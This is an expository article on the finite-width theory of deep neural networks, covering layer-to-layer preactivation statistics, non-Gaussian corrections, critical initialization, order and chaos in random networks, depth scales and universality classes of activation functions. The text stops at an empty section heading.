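# Finite-width theory of deep networks: how preactivation statistics change from layer to layer, and what this says about learned features

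## Random networks and nearly Gaussian distributions

A deep neural network is a function that passes its input through a stack of layers, each made of many units called neurons. Its behaviour depends on numbers called parameters, which start at random values and change during training until the outputs fit some data. The finite-width theory of deep networks starts from these random values. It treats a network as one draw from a family of random networks and calculates how the statistics of that family change from layer to layer. It then adds corrections in powers of 1/width, where the width is the number of neurons in a layer.

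The methods come largely from statistical physics. The main account is *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (Roberts and Yaida, 2021), a monograph that grew out of research with the mathematician Boris Hanin. In a simpler theory, where the width goes to infinity, the statistics become exactly Gaussian, but the data representations inside the network do not depend on the training target, as Helias, Lindner and colleagues point out in *Lecture notes* (2026). Practical networks do learn representations, which is the main reason for doing the harder finite-width calculation.

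### The layer equation

The standard specimen is the multilayer perceptron, in which every neuron in one layer feeds every neuron in the next. Each neuron forms a weighted sum of its incoming signals and adds a constant. The result is the neuron's preactivation, written $z$. For an input $x$ with $n_0$ components, such as the brightness values of an image's pixels, the preactivations are

$$z_i^{(1)}(x) = b_i^{(1)} + \sum_{j=1}^{n_0} W_{ij}^{(1)} x_j ,$$

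$$z_i^{(\ell+1)}(x) = b_i^{(\ell+1)} + \sum_{j=1}^{n} W_{ij}^{(\ell+1)}\, \sigma\!\left(z_j^{(\ell)}(x)\right).$$

Here $\ell$ numbers the layers, and $i$ and $j$ number the neurons. The $W$ are the weights, the $b$ are the biases, and $\sigma$ is the activation function. Two popular choices for $\sigma$ are the ReLU, which returns $z$ when $z$ is positive and zero otherwise, and the hyperbolic tangent, tanh. If $\sigma$ returned its input unchanged, the whole network would be equivalent to a single linear layer. The width $n$ is the number of neurons in a hidden layer (one between input and output), the depth $L$ is the number of layers, and the preactivations of layer $L$ are the network's output. Even a small network with four inputs, three hidden layers of five neurons and one output has 91 parameters.

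Training usually starts with each parameter drawn independently from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero. The biases have variance $C_b$ and the weights have variance $C_W/n$, where $n$ is the width of the previous layer. If every parameter started at zero instead, all the neurons in a layer would compute the same thing, and the layer would act as a single neuron.

The division by $n$ matters. Hold the incoming signals $\sigma_1, \dots, \sigma_n$ fixed and draw the weights. The variances of independent terms add, so the weighted sum has variance

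$$\sum_{j=1}^{n} \frac{C_W}{n}\,\sigma_j^2 = C_W \times (\text{average of } \sigma_j^2),$$

and the width drops out. Without the division, doubling a layer's width would double the variance of the next layer's preactivations. The bell shape itself matters much less. Roberts and Yaida note that another zero-mean weight distribution with the same variance changes the results only by terms of order 1/width.

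### One network and the ensemble

Drawing the parameters many times produces a collection of different networks with the same architecture, which physicists call an ensemble. People who use a network have only one, which is already trained and whose weights are all known, so it may seem odd to study the ensemble.

It is practical to study the ensemble because an engineer chooses only the width, the depth and the two variances, and the individual network is then drawn at random. Averages over the ensemble can also be easy to work out even when individual networks are too complex to analyze. In *Effective Theory of Deep Neural Networks*, a slide presentation of the book's results, Yaida notes that more parameters make each network more complex but make the averages simpler. Similarly, the pressure of steam obeys a simple law, though nobody can follow each molecule.

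The comparison with steam is weak in one respect, as Roberts and Yaida acknowledge early in their book. Training finely tunes a network's individual components, and a useful output depends on that tuning, whereas a steam engine doesn't depend on the position of any one molecule.

How well an ensemble average describes a single network therefore depends on the quantity being averaged. The mean square of the preactivations in layer $\ell$ measures the signal strength there. For networks of width $n$ with no biases, $C_W = 1$ and a linear activation function, Roberts and Yaida calculate that the variance of this quantity across draws is about $2\ell/n$ times the square of its average. At width 1,000, the signal strength in the fifth layer typically differs from the ensemble average by about 10%, so the average is a good guide to almost any single network. At width 50 and layer 25, the formula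 gives a typical deviation as large as the average, which makes the average a poor guide, but the approximation behind the formula has also broken down by then.

Averaging over random networks removes other quantities entirely, such as what a particular neuron responds to. Suppose neuron 17 of an image classifier responds to whiskers. If the network is trained again from a new random draw, neuron 203 might respond to them instead, or several neurons together might. The random ensemble treats all the neurons in a layer alike, and each one's preactivation averages to zero for every input, so such averages cannot single out neuron 17. They also don't guarantee how any particular network will behave. Helias and colleagues describe the results of these methods as average-case, in contrast to the rigorous worst-case bounds of statistical learning theory.

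### Covariance and Wick's theorem

For a fixed neuron and two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each draw of the parameters gives a pair of preactivations, $z_1$ and $z_2$. The covariance $K_{12} = \mathbb{E}[z_1 z_2]$, where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the ensemble, measures how much the two vary together. A large positive covariance means that most random networks respond similarly to the two inputs.

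In the first layer the inputs are fixed and only the parameters are random. A preactivation there is a sum of independent Gaussian terms, so it is exactly Gaussian, with covariance

$$K_{12} = C_b + \frac{C_W}{n_0}\sum_{j=1}^{n_0} x_{j;1}\,x_{j;2},$$

where $x_{j;1}$ is component $j$ of the first input. At infinite width every later layer is Gaussian too, and a recursion carries the covariance, now called the kernel, from each layer to the next.

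Gaussian distributions are convenient because so few numbers fix them. With mean zero, the covariances settle everything. For $N$ inputs that makes $N(N+1)/2$ numbers, and every other average follows from them by Wick's theorem. To average a product of several zero-mean Gaussian variables, list all the ways of splitting them into pairs, multiply the covariances of the pairs in each way, and add up the results. An odd number of variables gives zero. Four variables split into pairs in three ways:

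$$\mathbb{E}[z_1 z_2 z_3 z_4] = K_{12}K_{34} + K_{13}K_{24} + K_{14}K_{23}.$$

If all four are the same variable with variance $K$, the average is $3K^2$. Six variables allow fifteen pairings.

### The first sign of non-Gaussianity

Wick's theorem also gives a test for departures from a Gaussian distribution. We measure the four-variable average and subtract the three products of measured pair averages. The remainder, which physicists call the connected four-point correlator and statisticians call the fourth cumulant, is zero for a Gaussian.

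In a finite-width network, the preactivations after the first layer are not exactly Gaussian. If one layer's preactivations are held fixed and only the next layer's weights are drawn, the next layer is exactly Gaussian, with a variance set by the mean square of the incoming signals. That mean square is taken over only $n$ neurons, so it differs a little from draw to draw, and some networks have a wider Gaussian at this layer than others. Mixing Gaussians of different widths produces more extreme values, and more values near zero, than one Gaussian with the same overall variance.

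Nica and Ortmann (2026), in *Para-Gaussian Approximations of Random Deep Neural Networks*, put this in exact form: the fourth cumulant is a sum of covariances of that fluctuating quantity. With one input and no biases, a single neuron's fourth cumulant is three times its variance. For two different neurons $j$ and $k$ the result is

$$\mathbb{E}[z_j^2 z_k^2] - \mathbb{E}[z_j^2]\,\mathbb{E}[z_k^2] = \frac{V}{n}$$

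to leading order in 1/width, where $V$ is the four-point vertex, the quantity that finite-width theory follows from layer to layer. The two neurons have zero covariance. Still, they are not independent, because both inherit the same random variance, and when one is unusually large the other tends to be large as well.

For a ReLU network with weights scaled to keep the average variance at 1, $V$ equals 5 in the second layer, so at width 100 a single neuron's fourth cumulant there is $3 \times 5/100 = 0.15$. The cumulant grows with depth according to Nica and Ortmann's formula, $3[(1+5/n)^\ell - 1]$, which counts the first layer as $\ell = 0$. At width 100 this gives about 0.31, 0.65 and 1.43 for $\ell = 2$, 4 and 8. They compared a plain Gaussian and a Gaussian corrected for the fourth cumulant with roughly 17 million simulated draws per layer. The plain Gaussian fitted worse as depth increased,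 and the corrected one fitted better.

They also proved how fast the two approximations improve as the width $n$ grows. They measured the error by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. This error shrinks like $1/n$ for the Gaussian and like $1/n^2$ for the corrected version. The theorem applies to a fixed layer as the width grows, so it doesn't cover the case where depth and width grow together.

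The difference between zero covariance and independence matters in applications. *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025) studies when the outputs of a random network are independent. According to the paper, at infinite width it is enough to show that the covariances go to zero. At finite width a small non-Gaussian part remains, so zero covariance does not guarantee independence.

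### A small quartic term

The same departure has a description in terms of the probability density. Write the density as $p(z) \propto e^{-S(z)}$. The function $S$ is the negative log-probability, up to a constant, and physicists call it the action. For a single Gaussian variable it is $z^2/2K$. Now add a small fourth-power term with strength $g$:

$$S(z) = \frac{z^2}{2K} + \frac{g}{24}\,z^4 .$$

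Exact averages are now out of reach in general, but for small $g$ one can replace $e^{-gz^4/24}$ with $1 - gz^4/24$ and work out each piece by Wick's theorem. The average of $z^2$ moves from $K$ to $K - gK^3/2$. The average of $z^4$ moves from $3K^2$ to $3K^2 - 4gK^4$. Subtracting the three pairings leaves

$$\mathbb{E}[z^4] - 3\,\mathbb{E}[z^2]^2 = -gK^4 ,$$

up to terms of order $g^2$. The quartic term and the connected correlator are thus two views of one small effect. In the random networks above the correlator is positive, so $g$ is negative. Taken literally, a negative $g$ would make the density blow up at very large $z$, and the formula is safe only as an expansion around the Gaussian.

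With many variables, the quartic term also makes them depend on one another. A change of axes can always turn correlated Gaussian variables into independent ones, but it generally cannot once a quartic term is present. For $N$ variables, Roberts and Yaida count roughly $N^4$ quartic coefficients but only about $N^2$ parameters in a rotation. Physicists call this failure of independence an interaction. *Criticality in Neural Network Function Space through Wilsonian Fixed Points and Finite-Width Corrections* (2026) treats nonzero cumulants as traces of interaction in the ensemble rather than as numerical error.

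One could continue to sixth powers, eighth powers and so on. Roberts (2021), in *Why is AI hard and Physics simple?*, argues that a theory is useful only if it has far fewer parameters than the experiments it describes. Thirty variables form about a billion groups that might interact, and allowing at most four variables per group cuts the number to 31,900. Physicists impose such limits because they match observation. In wide networks the limit follows from the calculation, since the connected six-point correlator is of order $1/n^2$ and higher-order correlators are smaller still. *Finite-Width Neural Tangent Kernels from Feynman Diagrams* (2025) lists all the quantities needed at order $1/n$. For preactivations, these are $V$ and a first correction to the average covariance. Including the neural tangent kernel, which governs how training changes the outputs, adds that kernel's own correction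 and four more tensors.

### Coarse-graining and the renormalization group

Physicists have a general method for tracking how a statistical description changes as they remove fine detail. In a piece of iron, for example, each atom acts as a tiny magnet, or spin, that tends to line up with its neighbours. Coarse-graining divides the atoms into small blocks and replaces each block with one average spin. The new system has fewer spins and a similar description, but the strengths of the couplings between neighbours have changed. Repeating the step changes the couplings again, and the path they trace is called the renormalization-group (RG) flow. Despite the name, the steps do not form a group in the mathematical sense, because each one discards information and has no inverse.

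A fixed point is a description that coarse-graining leaves unchanged. Spins in hot iron point at random, and larger blocks of them look increasingly random, while larger blocks in cold iron look increasingly aligned. At one critical temperature in between, the pattern looks statistically the same at every scale, and repeated coarse-graining leads to a different fixed point. Magnets with different microscopic details can reach this same point because many of those details fade with each step. They then behave alike at large scales near the critical temperature, which physicists call universality. Roberts and Yaida draw an analogy to networks, though the match may not be exact. Averaging over one layer's preactivations to obtain the next layer's distribution corresponds to grouping spins into blocks, and activation functions correspond to materials.

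### Two meanings of "feature"

Roberts and Yaida connect this flow with a common account of image recognition, in which early layers detect edges, middle layers assemble fur and texture, and late layers assemble ears and tails. They use "feature" more broadly, to mean the function of the input that any neuron computes, whether or not a person could name it.

Researchers who inspect trained models often use "feature" differently, to mean a direction in activation space, which has one axis for each neuron in a layer. A "whisker" direction would be a combination of neurons whose combined activity rises when whiskers are in view. Each direction defines a function over inputs, since we can measure the activity along it for any image, but a function over inputs may not match any single direction in a given layer.

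Given the layer below, the preactivations in a random layer are independent Gaussian draws with the same covariance for every neuron. Rotating the axes of that layer's preactivation space leaves this distribution unchanged, so before training the ensemble has no special directions to reveal, even in principle. The ensemble may reveal more about functions over inputs, because the kernel compares inputs and its value varies between pairs. Training then breaks the rotational symmetry in each individual network, but the 1/width expansion describes training only while its corrections stay small. The central question is whether a theory of random and lightly trained ensembles can identify the features that a particular trained model uses.

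## Signals in infinitely wide networks, 1994 to 2018

The infinite-width theory began in Bayesian statistics. A Bayesian analysis of a neural network starts with a probability distribution over the weights, called a prior, and updates it on data. Choosing a sensible prior is hard because individual weights have no direct meaning. In *Priors for Infinite Networks*, Neal (1994) argued that a prior over weights matters through the distribution over functions it implies, and worked out how that distribution changes as a network with one hidden layer grows wider.

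### From one hidden layer to many

The output of such a network is a bias plus the sum of the hidden neurons' activations, each multiplied by a random weight. Every hidden neuron has its own weights, so for a fixed input the terms of the sum are independent and have the same distribution. If they also have finite variance, the central limit theorem implies that the suitably scaled sum approaches a Gaussian as the number of neurons grows. The outputs at any finite set of inputs become jointly Gaussian in the same way, which makes the limiting random function a Gaussian process. Neal concluded that with such priors there was no need to keep a network small to prevent overfitting.

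In *Computing with infinite networks*, Williams described Neal's argument as an existence proof because it did not give the covariance function that specifies the Gaussian process. Williams calculated that function for certain activation functions and weight distributions. This made it possible to compute an infinitely wide network's predictions without building a network, using matrix algebra whose running time grows as the cube of the number of training examples.

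Extending the result to deep networks took more than twenty years. In *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes*, Lee, Bahri and colleagues (2017) let the hidden layers become infinitely wide one at a time, starting with the first. When the first hidden layer is infinitely wide, the preactivations of the second layer are Gaussian and independent from neuron to neuron. The second layer's activations are then independent as well, so the central limit theorem applies again at the third layer, and so on to the output.

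This order of limits does not describe a real network, where every layer has a finite width and the preactivations that enter a layer are only roughly Gaussian and roughly independent. In *Gaussian Process Behaviour in Wide Deep Neural Networks*, Matthews, Rowland and colleagues (2018) proved that these small errors do not change the limit in the layers above. Their theorem lets all the layers widen together, even at very different rates. It requires Gaussian weights, a fixed number of layers and a continuous activation function that grows no faster than a straight line, as ReLU and tanh do. Without some bound on its growth, an activation function could turn Gaussian inputs into values so extreme that their mean does not exist.

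Matthews and colleagues also checked how wide a network has to be to behave like a Gaussian process. They compared 2,000 random ReLU networks with 2,000 draws from the matching Gaussian process, and found that the difference shrank with width at every depth they tried, but more slowly in deeper networks. They then compared full Bayesian predictions, using networks with three hidden layers of 50 neurons. The network and the Gaussian process agreed closely on five of six small datasets. On the sixth, which measured the drag on yacht hulls, the finite network predicted better. Each dataset had at most 100 training points because the network calculations were slow. One took 44 hours on ten processor cores, while the Gaussian process took a few seconds.

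### The kernel recursion

To find how the kernel $K$ changes from layer $\ell$ to layer $\ell+1$, take two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and multiply the preactivations that they produce in the same neuron $i$:

$$z_{i;1}^{(\ell+1)} z_{i;2}^{(\ell+1)} = \Big(b_i + \sum_{j} W_{ij}\,\sigma(z_{j;1}^{(\ell)})\Big)\Big(b_i + \sum_{k} W_{ik}\,\sigma(z_{k;2}^{(\ell)})\Big).$$

Now average over the biases and weights of layer $\ell+1$, holding the earlier layers fixed. The term $b_i^2$ gives $C_b$. Terms with one bias and one weight average to zero, since the two are independent and each has mean zero. A product of two weights, $W_{ij}W_{ik}$, averages to $C_W/n$ if $j$ and $k$ are the same neuron and to zero otherwise. This leaves

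$$C_b + C_W \cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \sigma(z_{j;1}^{(\ell)})\,\sigma(z_{j;2}^{(\ell)}).$$

So far the result is exact at any width. The average over neurons still depends on how the earlier layers happened to come out, and this is where infinite width helps. With infinitely many independent neurons, the average no longer varies from draw to draw and equals its expected value, and the pair $(z_{j;1}, z_{j;2})$ is Gaussian with the kernel of layer $\ell$ as its covariance. Therefore

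$$K_{12}^{(\ell+1)} = C_b + C_W\, \mathbb{E}_{K^{(\ell)}}\big[\sigma(z_1)\,\sigma(z_2)\big],$$

where the subscript on $\mathbb{E}$ gives the covariance of the Gaussian average. The first-layer covariance starts the recursion.

Each step depends only on the two variances, $K_{11}$ and $K_{22}$, and the covariance, $K_{12}$. The equation has no random terms, so two infinitely wide networks with the same architecture and the same $C_b$ and $C_W$ have identical kernels, even though their weights differ. Lee and colleagues note that other researchers had already derived the same recursion while studying how signals travel through random networks.

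### A ReLU network in numbers

The ReLU makes the Gaussian average easy. For a single input, $z$ is negative half the time and then contributes nothing, so the average of $\sigma(z)^2$ is half the average of $z^2$, and

$$K^{(\ell+1)} = C_b + \frac{C_W}{2}K^{(\ell)}.$$

With no biases, each layer multiplies the variance by $C_W/2$. Small departures from $C_W = 2$ add up quickly:

| $C_W$ | Factor per layer | Variance left after 10 layers | Variance left after 50 layers |
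|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 0.9 | 35% | 0.5% |
| 2.0 | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2.2 | 1.1 | 2.6 times the original | 117 times the original |

Practitioners ran into this problem before the theory was complete. Xavier initialization, an older recipe, has $C_W = 1$ in layers of equal width, so the variance of the signal halves at every layer of a ReLU network. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015) replaced it with $C_W = 2$. A 22-layer image classifier could still learn with Xavier initialization. A 30-layer one learned with $C_W = 2$ but did not converge with Xavier initialization, according to *On weight initialization in deep neural networks* (2017). That paper calculates that Xavier initialization makes the variance about 250 times smaller at layer 30 than at layer 22. Even with $C_W = 2$, the 30-layer network's first guess was wrong on 38.6% of test images, compared with 33.8% for a 14-layer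 network.

Preserving the size of each signal does not preserve the difference between two signals. Define the correlation between two inputs as $c = K_{12}/\sqrt{K_{11}K_{22}}$, and let $\theta$ be the angle whose cosine is $c$. For a ReLU network without biases, the formula that Lee and colleagues give for the kernel reduces to

$$c^{(\ell+1)} = \frac{\sin\theta + (\pi-\theta)\cos\theta}{\pi}.$$

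Two inputs with correlation 0 have correlation 0.32 one layer later, then 0.49, then 0.60, and about 0.99 after 50 layers. These values do not depend on the constant $C_W$, so no choice of weight variance prevents the correlation from approaching 1. Roberts and Yaida show that the difference between two inputs eventually shrinks like $1/\ell^2$ with depth $\ell$, which is slower than exponential decay.

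### Order and chaos

Because the output of tanh always lies between −1 and 1, the variance cannot explode, and the interesting behaviour is in the correlation between signals from different inputs. Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016), in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*, followed pairs of inputs through random tanh networks, using both the recursion and simulations with 1,000 neurons per layer. The variance of each signal typically reached a fixed point within about four layers, while the correlation took about twenty.

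The correlation that two inputs reach in deep layers depends on how large the weights are relative to the biases. Both inputs receive the same biases, which makes their preactivations more alike. Large weights push many neurons into the curved part of tanh, which makes the preactivations less alike. When $C_W$ is small for a given $C_b$, the effect of the biases is stronger, so the correlation between any two inputs converges to 1 and a deep network gives nearly the same output for every input. Poole and colleagues call this the ordered phase. When $C_W$ is large, the network is in the chaotic phase, where even two almost identical inputs become less correlated with depth until their correlation settles at some value below 1.

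Poole and colleagues illustrated this by feeding points on a circle into random networks. The circle contracted towards a point in the ordered phase, while in the chaotic phase it became an increasingly tangled curve whose total curvature grew exponentially with depth. They took this growth as a measure of how complicated a function a deep network can compute. But a complicated random function is not necessarily a good place to start training, since a network in the chaotic phase can map two nearly identical pictures of a cat to unrelated outputs.

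### Two susceptibilities

Two numbers describe how fast signals change with depth. One concerns the size of a single signal. Write $g(K)$ for the average of $\sigma(z)^2$ when $z$ has variance $K$, so that the recursion for one input is $K^{(\ell+1)} = C_b + C_W\,g(K^{(\ell)})$. Suppose that $K^*$ is a fixed point and that the variance in layer $\ell$ differs from it by a small amount $\Delta K^{(\ell)}$. Expanding $g$ to first order gives

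$$\Delta K^{(\ell+1)} = \chi_\parallel\,\Delta K^{(\ell)}, \qquad \chi_\parallel = C_W\,g'(K^*).$$

The factor $\chi_\parallel$ is called the parallel susceptibility because it describes changes to an input along its own direction, which make the input longer or shorter.

The other number concerns the difference between two inputs of equal length that lie close together. Let $D$ be the average of $(z_1 - z_2)^2$. In the next layer the biases cancel, because both inputs share them, and what remains is $C_W$ times the average of $(\sigma(z_1)-\sigma(z_2))^2$. For nearby inputs, $\sigma(z_1)-\sigma(z_2)$ is approximately the slope $\sigma'(z)$ times $z_1 - z_2$, and when the two lengths are equal the slope and the difference average separately. So

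$$D^{(\ell+1)} = \chi_\perp\,D^{(\ell)}, \qquad \chi_\perp = C_W\,\mathbb{E}_{K^*}\big[\sigma'(z)^2\big].$$

This is the perpendicular susceptibility, $\chi_\perp$, which describes the response to a small change at right angles to an input. Such a change leaves the input's length the same to first order. $\chi_\perp$ is less than 1 in the ordered phase and greater than 1 in the chaotic phase.

Both equations apply at every layer, so after $m$ layers a small deviation is $\chi^m$ times its original size. After 50 layers, about 8% of it remains if $\chi = 0.95$, and it has grown more than elevenfold if $\chi = 1.05$, provided it is still small enough for the approximation to hold. Only $\chi = 1$ avoids exponential change. Roberts and Yaida therefore define criticality by two conditions, $\chi_\parallel = 1$ and $\chi_\perp = 1$, both at the fixed point. At criticality the higher-order terms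 matter, and their behavior determines an activation function's universality class. For the ReLU both susceptibilities equal $C_W/2$, so $C_W = 2$ with no biases satisfies both conditions.

Poole and colleagues, and most work over the next two years, imposed only $\chi_\perp = 1$. For tanh this gives a line of critical settings, with one value of $C_W$ for each $C_b$. Adding the condition on $\chi_\parallel$ reduces the line to the single point $C_W = 1$, $C_b = 0$. Elsewhere on the line, a network quickly loses information about how large an input was but keeps information about how two inputs differ. The difference usually matters more for telling images apart, which may be why the weaker condition worked well in experiments.

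### How deep a network can be and still train

Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Information Propagation*, turned these rates into a prediction about training. Near the fixed point, the correlation between two inputs approaches its final value like $e^{-\ell/\xi}$, where $\xi$ is a number of layers that they call the depth scale. In the ordered phase

$$\xi = -\frac{1}{\ln \chi_\perp}.$$

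A susceptibility of 0.9 gives a depth scale of about 9.5 layers, and 0.99 gives about 100. In the chaotic phase, the correlation settles below 1, so the formula uses $C_W$ times the average of $\sigma'(z_1)\sigma'(z_2)$ at that final correlation. The depth scale is finite on either side of the boundary and infinite at the boundary.

Training adjusts each weight according to its gradient, the rate at which the error changes with that weight. It calculates the gradients by passing an error signal back from the last layer to the first. Schoenholz and colleagues found that each backward step multiplies the mean square of this signal by the same $\chi_\perp$, so gradients vanish in the ordered phase and explode in the chaotic phase. Their derivation treats the weights in the backward pass as independent of those in the forward pass, although both passes use the same weights. Even so, in random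 networks with 240 layers of 300 neurons, the gradients grew or shrank exponentially over many orders of magnitude, at about the predicted rates.

Schoenholz and colleagues hypothesized that a network can train only if information about its inputs reaches the last layer. To test this, they trained tanh networks between 10 and 300 layers deep, with $C_W$ between 1 and 4 and $C_b$ fixed at 0.05, on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Networks trained successfully up to a depth of about $6\xi$ and failed beyond it. The boundary followed the theoretical curve on both datasets, for short and long training runs and for two training algorithms. The theory predicts the shape of the curve but not the factor of 6, which came from the experiments. At that depth the difference between two inputs has shrunk by a factor of about 400, and the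 researchers did not know why training should fail there in particular.

Depth scales and gradients usually give similar predictions, so it isn't clear from these experiments alone which one limits training. Dropout, which turns off a random selection of neurons each time an input passes through the network, provided a way to separate them. Two copies of the same input lose different neurons and come out slightly different, so a correlation of 1 is no longer a fixed point and the critical line disappears. The size of the gradients can still be stable, but the depth scale is finite everywhere. Schoenholz and colleagues found that turning off just 1% of the neurons limited trainable depth to about 100 layers, and that the depth scale correctly predicted which networks would train. This is good evidence that the loss of differences between inputs affects training independently of gradient size.

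The original derivation of the depth scale did not cover unbounded activation functions such as the ReLU. *Critical initialisation for deep signal propagation in noisy rectifier neural networks* (2018) adapted the depth scale to ReLU networks whose signals are multiplied by random noise. The right weight variance for these networks is 2 divided by the mean square of the noise factor, compared with 2 without noise.

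The same critical line also appears when no weights are trained. Lee and colleagues used the kernel to classify images by Bayesian prediction with the Gaussian process, and plotted accuracy against $C_W$ and $C_b$. Accuracy was highest near the critical line and fell more steeply on either side for deeper kernels. Far from the line, a deep kernel assigns almost the same covariance to every pair of different images, and the remaining differences eventually become too small for the computer to represent.

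### Ten thousand layers

Image classifiers are usually convolutional networks, in which each neuron receives signals from a small patch of the image and the same weights apply at every position. The neurons are grouped into channels that each cover the whole image, and the number of channels serves as the width. Until 2018, engineers could train very deep convolutional networks only with additions such as residual connections or normalization. *Dynamical Isometry and a Mean Field Theory of CNNs* (Xiao, Bahri and colleagues, 2018) showed that carefully chosen initial weights were enough.

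They found that convolutional tanh networks have the same boundary between order and chaos as fully connected ones. In experiments with up to 600 layers, trainable depth again followed the predicted depth scale. At much greater depths, the critical variances were not enough for fast training. A 4,000-layer network that started on the critical line with Gaussian weights was still below 60% accuracy on MNIST after 90,000 training steps. Random guessing gives about 10%, so the network was learning, but very slowly.

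The reason is that $\chi_\perp$ is only the mean square of the factors by which a layer stretches or shrinks small changes in different directions. Even when it equals 1, changes in individual directions can still explode or vanish over thousands of layers. Xiao and colleagues therefore replaced the independent Gaussian weights with random orthogonal ones, which preserve the length of every signal, and kept the preactivations small enough for tanh to be nearly linear. This brings all the stretching factors close to 1, a condition called dynamical isometry. The 4,000-layer network then exceeded 60% accuracy after one pass through the data and reached 95% after 10,000 steps.

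Deep stacks of random convolutional layers also blur away an image's spatial detail, even at criticality, because each standard layer mixes every position with its neighbours. A 2,048-layer network of this type, with orthogonal weights, fitted its training images perfectly but classified only about 70% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. Xiao and colleagues removed the blurring by setting all the initial weights in each filter to zero except those at its centre. They then trained 10,000-layer networks that reached 99% on MNIST and 82% on CIFAR-10, with no more passes through the data than 1,250-layer networks needed.

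These experiments showed that a deeper network can be trainable without being more accurate. Test accuracy stopped improving somewhere in the tens or hundreds of layers, and a 50-layer network that kept the images at full resolution did better on CIFAR-10, at 89.9%. Xiao and colleagues concluded that residual connections probably improve what a network learns and also make it easier to train.

### Neurons that do not interact

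In the infinite-width limit, the neurons in a layer are jointly Gaussian with zero covariance, so they are independent. Lee and colleagues point out that this is true even of a network's outputs, although they all use the same hidden layer. For example, if we use Bayes' rule to update an infinitely wide digit classifier on examples of what its "7" output should be, the distribution of its "1" output doesn't change. In a finite network, the two outputs share a limited number of hidden neurons, so evidence about one output is also evidence about those neurons, and therefore about the other output.

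The kernel does not depend on the training target, so the Gaussian process predicts from a fixed set of functions, and learning changes only how much weight each one receives.

Lee and colleagues saw no clear advantage from learned representations in their experiments. With 45,000 training images from CIFAR-10, the best ReLU Gaussian process classified 55.7% of test images correctly, compared with 53.1% for the best ReLU network they trained in the ordinary way. On MNIST the figures were 98.8% and 98.6%. As trained networks grew wider, they became more accurate and came closer to the Gaussian process. However, the comparison covers only fully connected networks, which are a poor choice for photographs, as the much higher accuracy of the convolutional networks above suggests. It shows that some tasks need little feature learning, at least with that architecture, but it cannot explain the features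 that other trained networks do learn.

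## Universality classes of activation functions

A network's activation function determines whether it can satisfy both criticality conditions, $\chi_\parallel = 1$ and $\chi_\perp = 1$. A ReLU network can satisfy them at any signal strength, a tanh network only in the limit of very weak signals, and a sigmoid network not at all. Roberts and Yaida use these differences to sort activation functions into universality classes. Functions in the same class carry signals through a deep critical network in much the same way, even when their graphs look quite different.

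### Finding the critical settings

The three unknowns of a critical network, $C_W$, $C_b$ and the fixed point $K^*$, must satisfy three equations: the fixed-point equation and the two conditions on the susceptibilities. We can therefore expect any solutions to be isolated.

With $g(K)$ again standing for the average of $\sigma(z)^2$, the two susceptibilities can both equal 1 only if

$$g'(K) = \mathbb{E}_K\big[\sigma'(z)^2\big].$$

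This equation contains the activation function and $K$ but neither of the initialization variances. Roberts and Yaida scan over $K$ for solutions, then compute $C_W = 1/\mathbb{E}_K[\sigma'(z)^2]$ and $C_b = K - C_W\,g(K)$. Since $C_b$ is a variance, a solution is valid only if $C_b \geq 0$.

### Functions that preserve any variance

An activation function is scale-invariant if multiplying its input by any positive factor multiplies its output by the same factor. Its graph is two straight lines that meet at the origin, with slope $a_+$ on the right and $a_-$ on the left. The linear function has $a_+ = a_- = 1$, and the ReLU has $a_+ = 1$ and $a_- = 0$. The leaky ReLU replaces the zero with a small slope such as 0.1.

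For all of these, $g(K) = AK$ with $A = (a_+^2 + a_-^2)/2$, and both susceptibilities equal $A\,C_W$ for every $K$. The critical settings are $C_b = 0$ and $C_W = 1/A$, so the critical $C_W$ is 1 for the linear function, 2 for the ReLU and about 1.98 for that leaky ReLU. In an infinitely wide network, every variance is then a fixed point and stays the same from layer to layer. If $C_W$ is critical but $C_b > 0$, the variance rises by $C_b$ at each layer. Roberts and Yaida call this case semi-critical because the growth is linear rather than exponential.

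### How tanh loses variance

For small $z$, $\tanh z = z - z^3/3 + \dots$, and squaring this gives

$$\tanh^2 z = z^2 - \tfrac{2}{3}z^4 + \dots$$

The average of $z^2$ is $K$, and by Wick's theorem the average of $z^4$ is $3K^2$. So

$$g(K) = K - 2K^2 + \dots$$

The slope of tanh is $1 - z^2 + \dots$. To first order in $K$, the average of its square is $1 - 2K$ and the derivative of $g$ is $1 - 4K$. The two agree at $K = 0$, where both are 1, so the critical settings are $C_W = 1$ and $C_b = 0$.

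With these settings the recursion for a weak signal is $K^{(\ell+1)} = K^{(\ell)} - 2(K^{(\ell)})^2$. It is easier to solve for the reciprocal of $K$:

$$\frac{1}{K^{(\ell+1)}} = \frac{1}{K^{(\ell)}}\cdot\frac{1}{1-2K^{(\ell)}} \approx \frac{1}{K^{(\ell)}} + 2 .$$

Each layer adds about 2 to $1/K$. After $L$ layers $1/K$ is about $2L$ plus a constant, and at large depth

$$K^{(L)} \approx \frac{1}{2L}.$$

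The variance is about 0.01 after 50 layers and 0.005 after 100. This power-law decay is slower than exponential decay. If $C_W$ were 0.9, a weak signal would lose at least 10% of its variance at every layer, and less than 0.003% would remain after 100 layers.

The strength of the original signal affects only the constant, which matters less as $2L$ grows. If two weak signals start with variances 0.1 and 0.2, their variances differ by only about 5% after 50 layers. The gap between their variances shrinks like $1/L^2$.

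Differences in direction last longer. For two nearby inputs of equal length, the mean squared difference $D$ is multiplied at each layer by $\chi_\perp = 1 - 2K \approx 1 - 1/L$, so $D$ also falls like $1/L$. Since $D$ and $K$ shrink at the same rate, the angle between the two inputs is preserved to leading order. A critical ReLU network instead preserves the length of each input exactly, while the angle between inputs slowly shrinks toward zero. The two classes therefore differ in which information about an input reaches the last layer of a random network.

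According to Roberts and Yaida, the average variance in a tanh network of finite width $n$ and depth $L$ falls below the infinite-width value by a fraction of about $L/(3n)$, or 17% at width 100 and depth 50. Their equations imply that raising $C_W$ from 1 to $1 + 2/(3n)$ cancels the leading part of this shortfall. The ReLU needs no such adjustment. In both classes, the ratio of the four-point vertex $V$ to $K^2$ grows in proportion to depth.

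### Details that fade with depth

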